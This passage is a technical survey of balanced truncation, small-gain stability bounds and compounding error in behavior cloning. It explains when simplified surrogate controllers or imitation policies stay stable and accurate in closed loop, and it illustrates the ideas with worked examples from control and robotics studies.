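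## What do model-reduction error bounds guarantee inside a loop?

A stability margin sets a limit on a surrogate's worst-case error, but fitting a tree or a formula to recordings gives only an average error. *Balanced truncation*, available since the 1980s, produces a surrogate of a linear controller with memory, along with an upper bound on the surrogate's error.

A controller with memory keeps a list of internal numbers, ξ, and updates it at every step:

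ξ(t+1) = Aξ(t) + By(t)  and  u(t) = Cξ(t).

Here y is the observation, u is the action, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The controller's *order* is the length of its list of internal numbers. The law u = −1.05x has order zero because it uses only the current state. A controller that smooths out noise, or estimates a velocity it cannot measure, needs a higher order. Varga (2002) notes in *New Numerical Software for Model and Controller Reduction* that advanced design methods typically return a controller of about the same order as the plant model. A plant model with 40 states then leads to a controller with about 40 internal numbers, which is too many to follow by hand.

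### How balanced truncation works

An internal number matters to the controller's behavior only if the observations can move it and it can move the action. Two matrices measure these effects. The *controllability Gramian* P measures how strongly the observations excite each direction of the memory. The *observability Gramian* Q measures how much action would follow if the memory started in a given direction and no further observations arrived:

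P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

Q = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + …

Neither matrix is enough by itself, because both depend on the units of the memory. For example, a smoothing filter with a single internal number, ξ(t+1) = 0.9ξ(t) + 0.1y(t) and u(t) = ξ(t), has P = 0.01/(1 − 0.81) = 0.053 and Q = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the number looks hard to move but very influential. If the filter stores 10ξ instead of ξ, the two values swap, although every action stays the same. The product PQ is 0.277 in any units, and its square root, 0.526, is the filter's *Hankel singular value*.

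For a controller of order n, the procedure that Ren and colleagues set out amounts to this:

1. Solve two linear matrix equations for P and Q.
2. Change the coordinates of ξ so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix. This is the balancing step, and it is always possible for a stable controller with no redundant internal numbers.
3. Read off the diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, which are the Hankel singular values.
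4. Keep the first r coordinates and delete the other rows and columns of A, B and C.

If K is the original controller and Kᵣ the truncated one, then

‖K − Kᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ).

Enns derived this bound in *Model Reduction for Control System Design* (1985), a Stanford thesis that NASA published. The norm is the peak size of the difference over all frequencies. It is also the largest possible ratio of the size of the difference in action to the size of the observations, where a signal's size is the square root of its sum of squares over time.

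The bound can be close to the actual error. Deleting the filter's only internal number leaves a controller that always outputs zero, so the error is the filter itself, which has a peak gain of 1. The bound is 2 × 0.526 = 1.05.

The bound holds only if the controller is linear, does not change over time and is stable on its own. A minor technical condition is that no deleted value equals a kept one. The stability requirement is awkward because a controller can be unstable by itself and still stabilize a plant. Many useful controllers also contain an integrator, which adds up past errors without discounting them and so is exactly on the border between stable and unstable. The usual remedy is to split the controller into a stable part and an unstable part, and truncate only the stable part.

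More seriously, the bound compares the two controllers only on the *same* observations. It is a worst-case version of recorded-state error, and is much stronger than an average over one recording because it covers every possible recording. But the calculation doesn't include the plant. Once the truncated controller runs the plant, it gets different observations than the original would, so the same truncated controller, with the same bound, could be harmless on one plant and disastrous on another.

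### Adding the plant

The classical theorem on controller reduction gives sufficient conditions for a reduced controller Kᵣ to stabilize a plant G that the full controller K stabilizes. K and Kᵣ must have the same number of unstable modes, with none on the stability boundary, and the peak gain of (I − GK)⁻¹GΔ over all frequencies must be below 1, where Δ = Kᵣ − K.

The requirement on the mode count comes from the proof, which Ren and colleagues wrote out because they could not easily find one in the literature. As frequency varies, the determinant of I − GK traces a closed curve in the complex plane. By Nyquist's criterion, the number of times this curve winds around zero equals the number of unstable modes of the closed loop minus the number in the unconnected plant and controller. As K changes gradually into Kᵣ, the limit on the peak keeps the curve away from zero, so the winding number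 cannot change. If Kᵣ also has as many unstable modes as K, the closed loop must still have no unstable modes.

The factor in front of Δ is the gain from an action disturbance to the plant's output with the original controller in the loop. If the peak of this gain times the truncation bound is below 1, the reduced controller is guaranteed to stabilize the plant. This test needs only the Hankel singular values and the peak gain. Suppose a controller has the values 3, 1, 0.02 and 0.005, and we drop the last two. The bound on the error is 2 × (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.05. If the peak gain is 10, the product is 0.5 and stability is guaranteed. If the peak gain is 30, the product is 1.5 and the test is inconclusive, though the loop may still be stable. Dropping only the last value would lower the product to 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, which guarantees stability with a controller of order three instead of two.

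Whether it is safe to cut at the gap between 1 and 0.02 depends on the loop, but an engineer who looked only at the controller would cut there in both cases.

### Where in frequency accuracy matters

Multiplying two peaks is cautious, because the peaks may occur at different frequencies. The theorem itself requires only that the product stay below 1 at each frequency separately. The doubling plant with u = −1.05x shows how much this matters. Its loop amplifies a constant action error by 20 and an alternating one by only 0.51. Compare two surrogates:

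| Surrogate | Peak error | Peak of the weighted error | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(t) = −0.99x(t) | 0.06 | 1.2 | unstable, grows 1% per step |
| u(t) = −0.80x(t) − 0.25x(t−1) | 0.5 | 0.26 | stable, shrinks about 7% per step |

The stable surrogate's peak error is eight times the other's. But its error is 0.25 times the change in x since the previous step, so it is zero for constant signals, where this loop is fragile, and largest for alternating signals, where the loop barely responds. Ranking the two surrogates by unweighted error would therefore pick the wrong one.

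For a single loop, the weight is G/(1 − GK). At frequencies where GK is large, the weight is about 1/K in size, so an error is tolerable if it is small compared with the controller's gain. Where GK is small, the weight is about G. Most machines hardly respond to very fast signals, so G is small at high frequencies and errors there have little effect. At frequencies in between, where GK comes close to 1, the denominator nearly vanishes and even a small controller error can have a large effect.

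Varga warns that reduction methods that ignore the plant can cost a loop its performance and even its stability. The alternative is to put the weight into the reduction itself, so that the procedure spends its few remaining internal numbers where the loop needs them. Varga lists a one-sided weight for preserving stability, which is the factor from the theorem, and a two-sided weight for preserving performance. The reason for the second side follows from an identity:

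(I − GKᵣ)⁻¹ − (I − GK)⁻¹ = (I − GKᵣ)⁻¹ GΔ (I − GK)⁻¹.

The left side is the change in the closed loop's response when the surrogate replaces the policy. For small Δ, we can replace Kᵣ with K on the right side, which gives the error weighted on both sides. The two-sided weight is therefore better for predicting trajectories, while the one-sided weight is enough if the loop only needs to stay stable.

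Enns also introduced the standard way to balance with weights. It places the weights before and after the controller, computes the Gramians of the combined system, and uses the blocks that belong to the controller. With weights on both sides, truncation may produce an unstable result. An earlier fix guaranteed stability, but Varga and Anderson (2003), in *Accuracy-enhancing methods for balancing-related frequency-weighted model and controller reduction*, point out that it fails for the weights used in controller reduction, because cancellations make a Gramian zero. They propose modified Gramians that restore the guarantee.

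They also recommend an alternative to deletion, the *singular perturbation approximation*. It assumes that the discarded internal numbers settle instantly and keeps their steady effect on the action, so the response to constant signals is exactly right. In their example, which cuts a fourth-order model to order three, this lowers the weighted error from 0.112 to 0.065. It would be a natural choice for a loop like the doubling plant's, where constant errors do the most damage.

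### A power plant with 42 states

Codrons, Bendotti and colleagues tested these ideas in *A Comparison Between Model Reduction and Controller Reduction* on a model of a pressurized water reactor, a common type of nuclear power plant. They took a linear model with 42 states, for operation near 95 percent of full power, from a detailed simulator at the French utility EDF. They wanted to replace two simple controllers with a single one that makes electrical output follow demand and keeps the water level in the condenser steady. They designed it using *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control, which minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions when measurements are noisy.

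An engineer can get a small controller by simplifying the plant model and designing a controller for it, or by designing a large controller and then simplifying that. Codrons and colleagues tried both, with and without weights that account for the closed loop. They dropped nine nearly redundant states from the model before designing the large controller, which had order 40. They then applied steps in power demand and in two valve openings, and compared the responses over 150 seconds.

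| Method | Order 14 | Order 11 | Order 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the plant model, no loop weights | destabilizes the plant | – | – |
| Simplify the plant model, with loop weights | very good | acceptable, but visibly off | – |
| Simplify the controller, no loop weights | almost the same as order 40 | close to order 40 | unacceptable |
| Simplify the controller, with loop weights | almost the same as order 40 | close to order 40 | very close to order 40 |

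The failure in the top row came from a seven-state plant model. The design adds seven filter states, so the controller has order 14. Without loop weights, Codrons and colleagues had to keep 12 states in the model, and so 19 in the controller, to stabilize the plant. The seven-state model came with the usual error bound of twice the sum of the discarded values, but that bound applied only to the model's error, not to the controller designed from it.

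The bottom two rows are closer to replacing a trained policy because they start from a finished controller. Reducing the controller without accounting for the loop did no visible harm down to order 11, but it ruined the result at order 9. The weighted reduction at order 9 still gave nearly the same responses as the full controller. A good match at one order is therefore weak evidence that the next smaller order will also match.

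The results also depended on the weights. Codrons and colleagues first weighted only the power output and the water level, and the control signals oscillated badly at order 11 and below. They got the good results only after weighting the valve commands as well, in the same proportions as in the original design criterion. For a trained network, such proportions might come from the reward function, but a reward is rarely a simple sum of squares.

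They conclude that closed-loop methods are always preferable, but they tested only one plant, on its own linear model, which is weak support for "always". In their summary, they also rank simplifying the controller without weights below simplifying the model with weights, among controllers of the same order, but their own responses at order 11 showed the opposite. The contrast at order 9 is still hard to dismiss.

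The order-40 controller was unstable on its own, so plain balanced truncation did not apply to it. Codrons and colleagues instead wrote it as a ratio of two stable systems and truncated the pair. For example, an integrator (1/s in continuous time) is the ratio of 1/(s+1) to s/(s+1), both stable. The error bound then applies to the pair and limits the *gap metric*, a distance between the sets of input and output signals that two systems allow. This distance is meaningful even when the systems are unstable.

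### From stability to cost

A certificate of stability says little about how well the loop will run. For LQG problems, Ren and colleagues bound the cost as well. Let g be the closed-loop gain, ‖Δ‖ the peak of the controller error, and J(K) the cost with controller K, meaning the long-run average of squared outputs plus squared actions. If g‖Δ‖ is below 1 and Δ is stable, the reduced controller stabilizes the plant and

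J(Kᵣ) ≤ (J(K) + S) / (1 − g‖Δ‖)²,

where S collects terms that shrink to zero with the error. In the example with a bound of 0.05 and a gain of 10, the denominator is 0.25. The certificate thus leaves room for the cost to quadruple, and somewhat more because of S. To keep the factor below 1.25, we would need a product of about 0.1. Anyone who wants to predict performance should therefore ask for a much smaller product than someone who only needs stability.

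In practice the change can be far smaller than this ceiling. Ren and colleagues took a third-order controller with one unstable mode and removed one internal number from its stable part. Balanced truncation left an error of 0.0000027 and a cost of 8.0552, the same as before to four decimals. *Modal truncation*, which deletes a whole mode instead of balancing first, left an error of 0.058 and raised the cost to 8.9928, an increase of about 12 percent. In five other randomly generated loops, the relative change in cost rose almost in proportion to the error, but the slope differed for each loop. These test cases are somewhat artificial, because they generated each controller first and then computed a plant that it stabilizes.

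They also show that a reduced controller need not keep every unstable mode. For loops with one observation and one action, they give a condition under which an engineer can delete an unstable mode that is not an integrator. In their example, the original controller had a cost of 343.2 and the reduced one a cost of 58.2. This is an excellent engineering result, but the reduced controller is a poor surrogate because its cost underestimates the original's by a factor of nearly six. The theoretical upper bound was no help here, because it was well above even the original cost.

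For one class of plants, stability does not depend on the size of the error. Breiten, Morandin and Schulze (2021), in *Error bounds for port-Hamiltonian model and controller reduction based on system balancing*, study *port-Hamiltonian* systems, whose equations track stored energy and which cannot generate energy internally. If the controller is also port-Hamiltonian and the connection conserves power, the whole loop is port-Hamiltonian, so its stored energy cannot grow by itself. Ordinary LQG controllers generally lack this structure, so Breiten and colleagues choose design weights that produce it. They then reduce the controller by balancing, with an error bound in the gap metric that they can compute in advance. The doubling plant is outside this class because it is unstable without control.

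### What carries over to neural networks

Most of the neural policies described so far are memoryless, meaning their actions depend only on the current observation. Such a policy may have thousands of weights, but its order is zero, so it has no internal state to balance or truncate and no Hankel singular values.

A network without a state can be treated as if it had one by taking its layers as time steps. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) do this in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*. They estimate which directions in each hidden layer the data excite and which affect the output, then count the directions that do both. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, sizing the hidden layers by this count reduced their total width from 4,608 to 1,339, while accuracy went from 54.45 to 54.44 percent.

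The paper acknowledges that the classical theory does not apply directly to such networks, so the factor-of-two bound does not carry over. The count also sets only the layer widths of a new network, which is then trained. Two networks that each classify 54 percent of images correctly could be right on largely different images, so equal accuracy does not establish that the small network predicts the large one.

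The classical bound does apply to networks with *state-space layers*. Each layer contains a linear system of the form at the start of this section, with its own A, B and C, and the nonlinear functions come between the layers. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) truncate these systems during training, usually in four attempts over the first tenth of the training steps. At each attempt, they compute a layer's Hankel singular values and keep just enough of the largest to make up a chosen share of the total, such as 90 percent. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average state dimension from 384 to about 93. Accuracy was 85.7 percent, compared with 86.5 for the full network and 81.8 for a network that was small from the start.

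Keeping 90 percent of the total gives only a loose guarantee. The discarded values can add up to a tenth of the sum, and the error bound is twice that, so the layer's error could be as large as a fifth of the sum. If the values decay slowly, that may be comparable to the layer's peak gain. The bound also applies only at the moment of truncation. The remaining nine-tenths of training changes the weights again, so the finished small network does not approximate any finished large one.

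In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) truncate after training instead, which is closer to building a surrogate. They found that the Hankel singular values decay slowly after ordinary training, so little of the state can be removed without losing much accuracy. To make them decay faster, they add the sum of the values to the training loss. With this penalty, a network that reads handwritten digits one pixel at a time was still 98.9 percent accurate after they removed 80 percent of its state. Without the penalty, accuracy after the same truncation was 11 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The penalty is not always enough. On PATH-X, a task about tracing paths in images read as sequences of 16,384 pixels, accuracy was 88 percent after removing 60 percent of the state but only 54 percent, close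 to guessing, after removing 80 percent.

Someone who receives a finished policy cannot use this remedy, because no linear change of coordinates alters the Hankel singular values. They can still compute the values and hope they decay quickly. The error bounds in both methods assume fixed matrices, but in some popular state-space networks the matrices depend on the input.

These three compression papers test classification, where the network's output never affects its next input. The reactor study, the LQG bounds and the weighted reduction methods do include a plant in the loop, but they cover only linear controllers.

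### Incremental gain

We need a measure that works for nonlinear systems to turn a bound on each layer into a bound on a loop. The gains so far compare a signal with zero, which is enough in a linear system because the difference between two responses is itself a response. That isn't enough in a nonlinear system, so we use *incremental gain*, the smallest number Γ such that, for any two input signals, the outputs never differ by more than Γ times the difference between the inputs.

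In a network with several layers, the incremental gains of the later layers multiply the error of an earlier one. For example, a network might have three state-space layers, each truncated with an error bound of 0.05. If each layer can at most double a difference between its inputs, and the signal entering a layer is never larger than the observation signal, then the first layer's error can reach 0.2 at the output, the second's can reach 0.1, and the third's can reach 0.05, for a total of up to 0.35. In a loop with a gain of 10, an error of 0.35 fails the small-gain test, although 0.05 would pass.

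The loop itself also has an incremental gain, from action disturbances to trajectories. Let x be the trajectory under the original policy and x̂ the trajectory under the surrogate, from the same starting state. As in the small-gain derivation, the surrogate's loop is the original loop with the surrogate's error as a disturbance, while the original trajectory has no disturbance. If the error never exceeds ε times the largest value of |x̂|, then

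‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Γε‖x̂‖ ≤ Γε(‖x‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖),

where ‖x‖ is the largest value of |x| up to some time. When Γε is below 1, this rearranges to

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Γε/(1 − Γε) × ‖x‖.

Neither policy has to be linear or have memory. The bound accounts for the plant because Γ is a property of the whole loop. The result also directly bounds the difference between the trajectories, which a stability certificate does not.

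A finite Γ is hard to find. With the one-neuron policy u = −1.5tanh(x) on the doubling plant, two nearby states move closer together only where the slope of the closed loop, 2 − 1.5(1 − tanh²x), is below 1 in absolute value, which means |x| below 0.66. Yet the policy recovers from any start within about 1.29 of zero. When |x| is between 0.66 and 1.29, the state is returning to zero, but nearby trajectories still spread apart, at least for a step or two.

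If the state stays within |x| ≤ 0.4, the slope is at most 0.72 and Γ is about 3.5. The surrogate u = −1.43tanh(x) has an ε of 0.07, so Γε is about 0.25 and the two trajectories can differ by at most a third of the largest state. For a trajectory starting at 0.4, that bound is 0.13, while the actual difference peaks at 0.033, on the second step. For a larger network, we can't get the slope from a formula like this, and Γ would have to come from an analysis of the whole loop, such as the incremental robustness bounds for neural feedback systems mentioned earlier.

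## How does action error grow along a trajectory?

The incremental-gain bound requires the surrogate's worst error, as a fraction of the state, everywhere the surrogate goes. A recording provides only the average error on states the original visited, which is weaker information. Researchers in *imitation learning*, who train policies to copy recorded behavior, have tried to bound the rollout using that average. They call the original policy the *expert*, and they call fitting a new policy to its recorded actions *behavior cloning*, which is also how most surrogates are made.

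In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. The reasoning is short. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and at every step of the original's run the surrogate has a chance of at most ε of choosing a different action. Until the first mismatch, the two runs are identical. After a mismatch, the worst case is an extra cost of 1 at that step and every later one. Over T steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most

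ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1) = εT(T+1)/2.

This comes to about 20 for a 200-step cart-pole run with a surrogate that picks the wrong push in one of every thousand states. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be 0.2.

The argument needs the surrogate to match the policy's action exactly, which is realistic when the policy chooses between left and right but not when it chooses a force. The surrogate u = −1.43x disagrees with u = −1.5x in every state except zero, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data doesn't help. From n exact samples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, a learner can reduce the typical error to about 1/n, but the chance of an exact match at a new point stays at zero. Rounding the forces to a grid makes exact matches possible again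 but adds a rounding error that can itself grow along the trajectory.

### When deviations die out

For continuous actions, we need to know what the loop does to a small difference. Take two runs of the same loop with different starting states, x(1) and x′(1), and different extra actions, d and d′, added to the policy's own. The loop is *exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

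|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ Cρᵗ|x(1) − x′(1)| + C(|d(t) − d′(t)| + ρ|d(t−1) − d′(t−1)| + … + ρᵗ⁻¹|d(1) − d′(1)|).

The constant ρ sets how fast an old difference fades, and C allows for growth at first. Summing the weights gives an incremental gain of at most C/(1 − ρ). The doubling plant with u = −1.05x has C = 1 and ρ = 0.95, so this bound is the earlier factor of 20.

Simchowitz and colleagues bound the difference in cost by the recorded-state error, provided that the *surrogate's* loop has this property. One way to see why is to imagine a series of runs. In run h, the original controls the plant for the first h steps and the surrogate controls it for the rest. Run 0 is the surrogate's rollout, and run H is the original's.

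Runs h−1 and h are identical up to step h, where both are in a state that the original reached. At that step, run h−1 takes the surrogate's action and run h takes the original's. The surrogate then controls both runs. Any difference between neighboring runs therefore comes from a single action error, d, which is a recorded-state error.

Suppose the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the state or the action. The error then costs at most d at once. After k more steps, the states differ by at most Cρᵏ⁻¹d and the surrogate's actions by at most L times as much, where L is the surrogate's Lipschitz constant. The cost at that step differs by at most (1 + L)Cρᵏ⁻¹d. Adding up all the steps gives

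d + (1 + L)Cd/(1 − ρ) ≤ d × C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ).

Adding up all the handovers gives the result:

cost difference ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × (sum of the recorded-state errors over the run).

If the average error per step is fixed, this bound grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. When u = −1.43x is the surrogate for u = −1.5x, ρ is 0.57 and L is 1.43, so the factor is 8.0. Starting from x = 1, the recorded-state errors are 0.07, 0.035 and so on, which sum to 0.14, so the bound is 1.1. If the loss at each step is |x|, the actual difference in total loss is 0.33.

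The small-gain condition used the original's loop and the surrogate's worst error. Here an average error is enough, but the surrogate's own loop must be stable. For the earlier surrogate u = −0.9x, the errors on the recorded states sum to only 1.2, and the original's loop is stable, with ρ = 0.5. But the surrogate's loop factor is 1.1, so the state grows without bound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes such an error as a disturbance to the original's loop. The original's loop would recover from any bounded disturbance, but this disturbance grows exponentially.

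For a linear law and a linear plant model, one eigenvalue calculation shows whether the surrogate's feedback loop is stable, which is a good reason to prefer a simple surrogate. Trees are harder to check because they have no Lipschitz constant, so the bound doesn't cover the tree described earlier, even though that tree keeps the doubling plant's state near zero.

### Two plants with identical recordings

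It would be convenient if a close fit to a stable original guaranteed a stable surrogate. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it doesn't, even for a plant that settles without any control. Their proof starts from a pair of plants with two state variables, p and q, and two actions. Setting the one free parameter in their construction to 0.2 gives these:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.2p + 0.3q + u₁ | −0.95p + 0.3q + u₁ |
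| Next q | −0.3p + 0.6q + u₂ | 0.6q + u₂ |
| Its expert | u₁ = −1.2p − 0.3q, u₂ = 0.3p | u₁ = 0.95p − 0.3q, u₂ = 0 |
| Loop with its expert | p becomes 0, q shrinks 40% per step | p becomes 0, q shrinks 40% per step |

If every recording starts with p = 0, then p stays at 0, both experts apply u₁ = −0.3q and u₂ = 0, and the two sets of recordings are identical. A surrogate that copies them must have the form u₁ = ap − 0.3q near zero, but the data don't determine a. Plant 1 is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes any deviation in p grow by 7.5 percent per step on either plant. Using one expert on the other's plant multiplies the deviation by 2.15 per step.

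Both plants are stable without control. But plant 1 is stable only because p and q limit each other's growth. To fit the recordings, the surrogate has to copy the term −0.3q, which cancels q's effect on p.

With purely linear experts p would never leave 0, so the full construction adds a source of small errors. Half of the runs start in another region, where the expert follows a curved function that a learner can estimate only approximately. The estimation error pushes p slightly off zero on the first step, and the loop does the rest. The theorem compares two quantities. A learner can get the recorded-state error down to the order of some small ε. Yet for any simple imitator, there is a plant in the family on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

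1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a cap,

where H is the number of steps. The growth factor is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The cap is lower for imitators that may be steeper or more sharply curved.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on this construction. As training continued, the networks' error on held-out recordings fell, but they performed worse in rollouts. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the plant recovers from random pushes by itself.

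### What changes when we can query the network

The lower bound assumes that the learner does not know the plant. A learner who knew the plant could keep only the policies that stabilize it, and the favorable bound would apply to those. The lower bound also assumes that the learner can't ask the expert anything after the recordings end, and that the imitator is smooth, has no memory, and any randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

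This construction no longer works if the last assumption is dropped. For example, a policy could use a = −1.2 on odd steps and a = 0.95 on even ones. On the wrong plant, the first action makes p overshoot by a factor of 2.15, and the second brings it to zero. No such policy helps if the plant may be unstable without control. In that case, Simchowitz and colleagues prove error growth of at least 2ᴴ, again up to a cap, for any kind of imitator, provided the state has enough dimensions. Even then, if the recorded states spread out enough in every direction, plain behavior cloning has an error bound that grows only in proportion to H.

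Someone extracting a surrogate from a network is usually in a much better position than this learner. In the two-plant example, a single query at p = 1, q = 0 resolves the ambiguity, because the action there is either −1.2 or 0.95. A simulator would also expose a bad surrogate, because it visibly diverges. The lower bound therefore applies in full only to surrogates built from logs alone, such as the logs of a controller that nobody can run any more.

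Queries don't remove the difficulty entirely. We can easily query every direction when there are two state variables, but a network that reads camera images has far too many directions to query, and which ones matter depends on the plant. The theorem is also about missing information, whereas a readable surrogate often lacks capacity. A tree with ten leaves can't match a large network however many queries we make. Some error always remains, and whether it grows depends on the closed loop formed by the surrogate and the plant, so that loop needs to be tested.

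### Acting without looking

Robot-learning researchers often use *action chunking*, in which a policy learns to predict a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before observing again. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent error from growing exponentially if the plant is incrementally stable without control.

In a small example, the plant is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), and the original policy, u = −0.9x, brings the state to zero in one step, so all later actions in a recording are zero. A surrogate gets the first action badly wrong and returns +0.2x. If it observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by 10 percent each time and reaches 1.61 times its starting size after five steps. If it instead plans five actions at once, it applies 0.2x and then four zeros, as in the recordings. The deviation rises to 1.1 times its starting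 size and then falls to 0.72 before the surrogate observes the state again. With plans of two actions, the deviation would shrink by only 1 percent per plan.

The same technique would work very badly on the doubling plant, because every unobserved step doubles the deviation. But many robot policies command positions, and a fast low-level controller drives the motors to them. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with this inner controller included, the system the policy commands is stable.

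When a plant is not stable on its own, they add random noise to the expert's actions during recording and capture how the expert responds to the consequences. In the two-plant example, noise would move p away from zero and expose a. They prove that this prevents the error from growing exponentially, without further rounds of querying the expert. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

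Chunking is less attractive for a surrogate than for a robot that only has to finish its task. If the original policy reacts at every step, a surrogate that acts for five steps without new observations may reproduce an undisturbed trajectory but mispredict the response to a push in the middle of a chunk.

### The same error on different machines

The low-level controller also affects how much a given action error matters. Most position-controlled robot arms use a *proportional-derivative* controller, which applies a torque of K_p times the distance to the target minus K_d times the speed, plus a correction for gravity. The policy supplies the target, and an error in it changes the torque by K_p times that error. An arm with a higher K_p (a stiffer arm) therefore follows a wrong command more forcefully.

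*Tune to Learn* (2026) compared many controller settings and found that behavior cloning works best with low stiffness and high damping. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) extended that paper's explanation to runs of finite length. If the action errors are random and independent, the variance of the arm's position is proportional to K_p/K_d, the ratio of stiffness to damping. In 50,000 simulated runs per setting with identical error statistics, the position error exceeded a limit in 1 percent of runs at K_p = 50 and K_d = 40, and in 75 percent at K_p = 100 and K_d = 20.

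Seo then trained networks to pick up a can with a simulated arm, using the same expert trajectories for every setting but recalculating the commands that would produce them. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Stiffness | Damping ratio | Error on held-out recordings | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.679 | 0% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 21.3% |
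| 200 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the smallest recorded-state error failed most often. The errors are not fully comparable, because the commands differ from row to row and a unit of error means something different in each. Recorded-state error would still have misled anyone who used it to choose between settings.

Seo instead adds a small pulse to one action of the trained policy and measures the largest deviation that follows. Squaring that deviation and multiplying it by the action error near the rollouts gives a score that ranks all four settings correctly. This test needs no model of the plant, only a simulator or a machine that can safely take a small pulse, so it would suit surrogates well.

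The rate ρ alone would have been a poor guide to safety. In the 50,000-run simulations, the safest setting had the slowest decay, with ρ about 0.974 per step, compared with 0.819 for the worst. It was safer because less of each error reached the arm's motion. But if the target is always wrong by the same amount, the arm settles that far from where it should be, whatever the gains. A surrogate's errors are often systematic in this way, and the variance formula then underestimates the resulting error.

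### An error that the recordings cannot contain

In *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, Xia, Li and Mou (2026) found exponential growth in a physical model rather than a specially built one. A plasma is a gas of charged particles, and small ripples in it can grow through the electric field they create. The expert in this one-dimensional model uses every particle's position and velocity to cancel the field exactly, and the ripples then die away.

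The theorem concerns a hand-built policy. The recordings contain only ripples of one wavelength. The policy cancels that wavelength perfectly, does not act on a shorter one that is also unstable, and adds a constant error of size ε at the shorter wavelength. Its error on the recorded states is exactly ε at every moment. When it controls the plasma, the field at the shorter wavelength grows like e^(0.257t), doubling about every 2.7 units of time, until it is no longer small. Reducing ε only delays this, by about 27 units of time for a thousandfold reduction.

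Xia and colleagues also prove a bound for policies whose error is small on the states they produce. The electric field then stays below a decaying term plus a multiple of ε^(1/2)(1 + t)⁹, for a time that lengthens as ε shrinks. This bound grows polynomially instead of exponentially, which matters for extremely small errors, but it is very loose for realistic ones. With the constants set to 1 and an ε of one billionth, it already exceeds 1 at t = 3.

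The simulations are more persuasive. Two policies that received readings from only four density sensors were trained on 400 and 1,200 expert trajectories. Both eventually let the field grow, though the policy trained on 1,200 did so later. A third policy was trained on the same 400 trajectories plus 800 from one round of DAgger, which collects the expert's actions for states the learner visits. It stayed much closer to the expert over 10 test runs, with no more data than the 1,200-trajectory policy.

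The same paper includes a contrasting result for linear plants with a finite number of states. If the expert is a linear law plus a constant, and the recorded states vary in every direction, a small enough error on those states guarantees a stable surrogate for runs of any length. How small the error must be depends on the original policy's stability margin. The surrogate u = −0.98x explained 99.6 percent of the squared action of u = −1.05x, but its error was still too large for this guarantee.

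### Measured growth on robot arms

All of these bounds assume a value of ρ. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured error growth directly on twelve simulated tasks for robot arms. At many states, Goyal added an error of about the policy's usual size to one action and tracked the distance from an undisturbed run. In one version, the arm replayed the remaining actions without observing anything, and in the other, the policy observed the state and replanned at every step. When the trend was clear enough to trust, a state counted as stable if the fitted distance at least halved over the measurement window and as unstable if it at least doubled.

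Over 24 steps of blind replay on each task, at most 5.5 percent of states were stable and between 3 and 31 percent were unstable. In most states the distance changed too little to count as either. Replanning often stopped the growth but almost never turned it into decay. These results fit poorly with the chunking theorem's assumption that the plant shrinks errors, and with the hope that a trained policy will correct its own errors.

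The results are also far from the exponential lower bound. The median growth rates over 24 steps amount to a 15 to 87 percent increase in the distance between runs, whereas a growth rate of 1.05 per step would more than triple it. The runs separated quickly during the first few steps and then stayed roughly the same distance apart. On the block-lifting task, 70 percent of recorded states were unstable over 8 steps but only 21 percent over 24. Extrapolating from the first 8 steps would therefore badly overestimate the later error.

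One plausible reason for the plateau is that an arm that moves slightly too far and then continues with the planned movements stays displaced. A single error then neither grows nor fades, as in a loop with ρ = 1. If a surrogate made a similar error at every step, its distance from the original's path would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

### Does compounding error explain the failures?

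Compounding error is the usual explanation when a cloned policy does well on recordings but badly on the robot. Several studies from 2026 tested that explanation by examining why action chunking helps so much.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, suspected that executing several actions between observations helps when the expert relies on memory that the policy lacks. A person who pauses before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that sees only the last two frames does not, so it may hover forever. They trained such policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many actions they executed between observations. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With scripted or trained experts that used no information beyond the two frames, observing before every action worked best on all four tasks.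 When they added pauses and hidden plans to the scripted expert, executing more actions between observations helped again.

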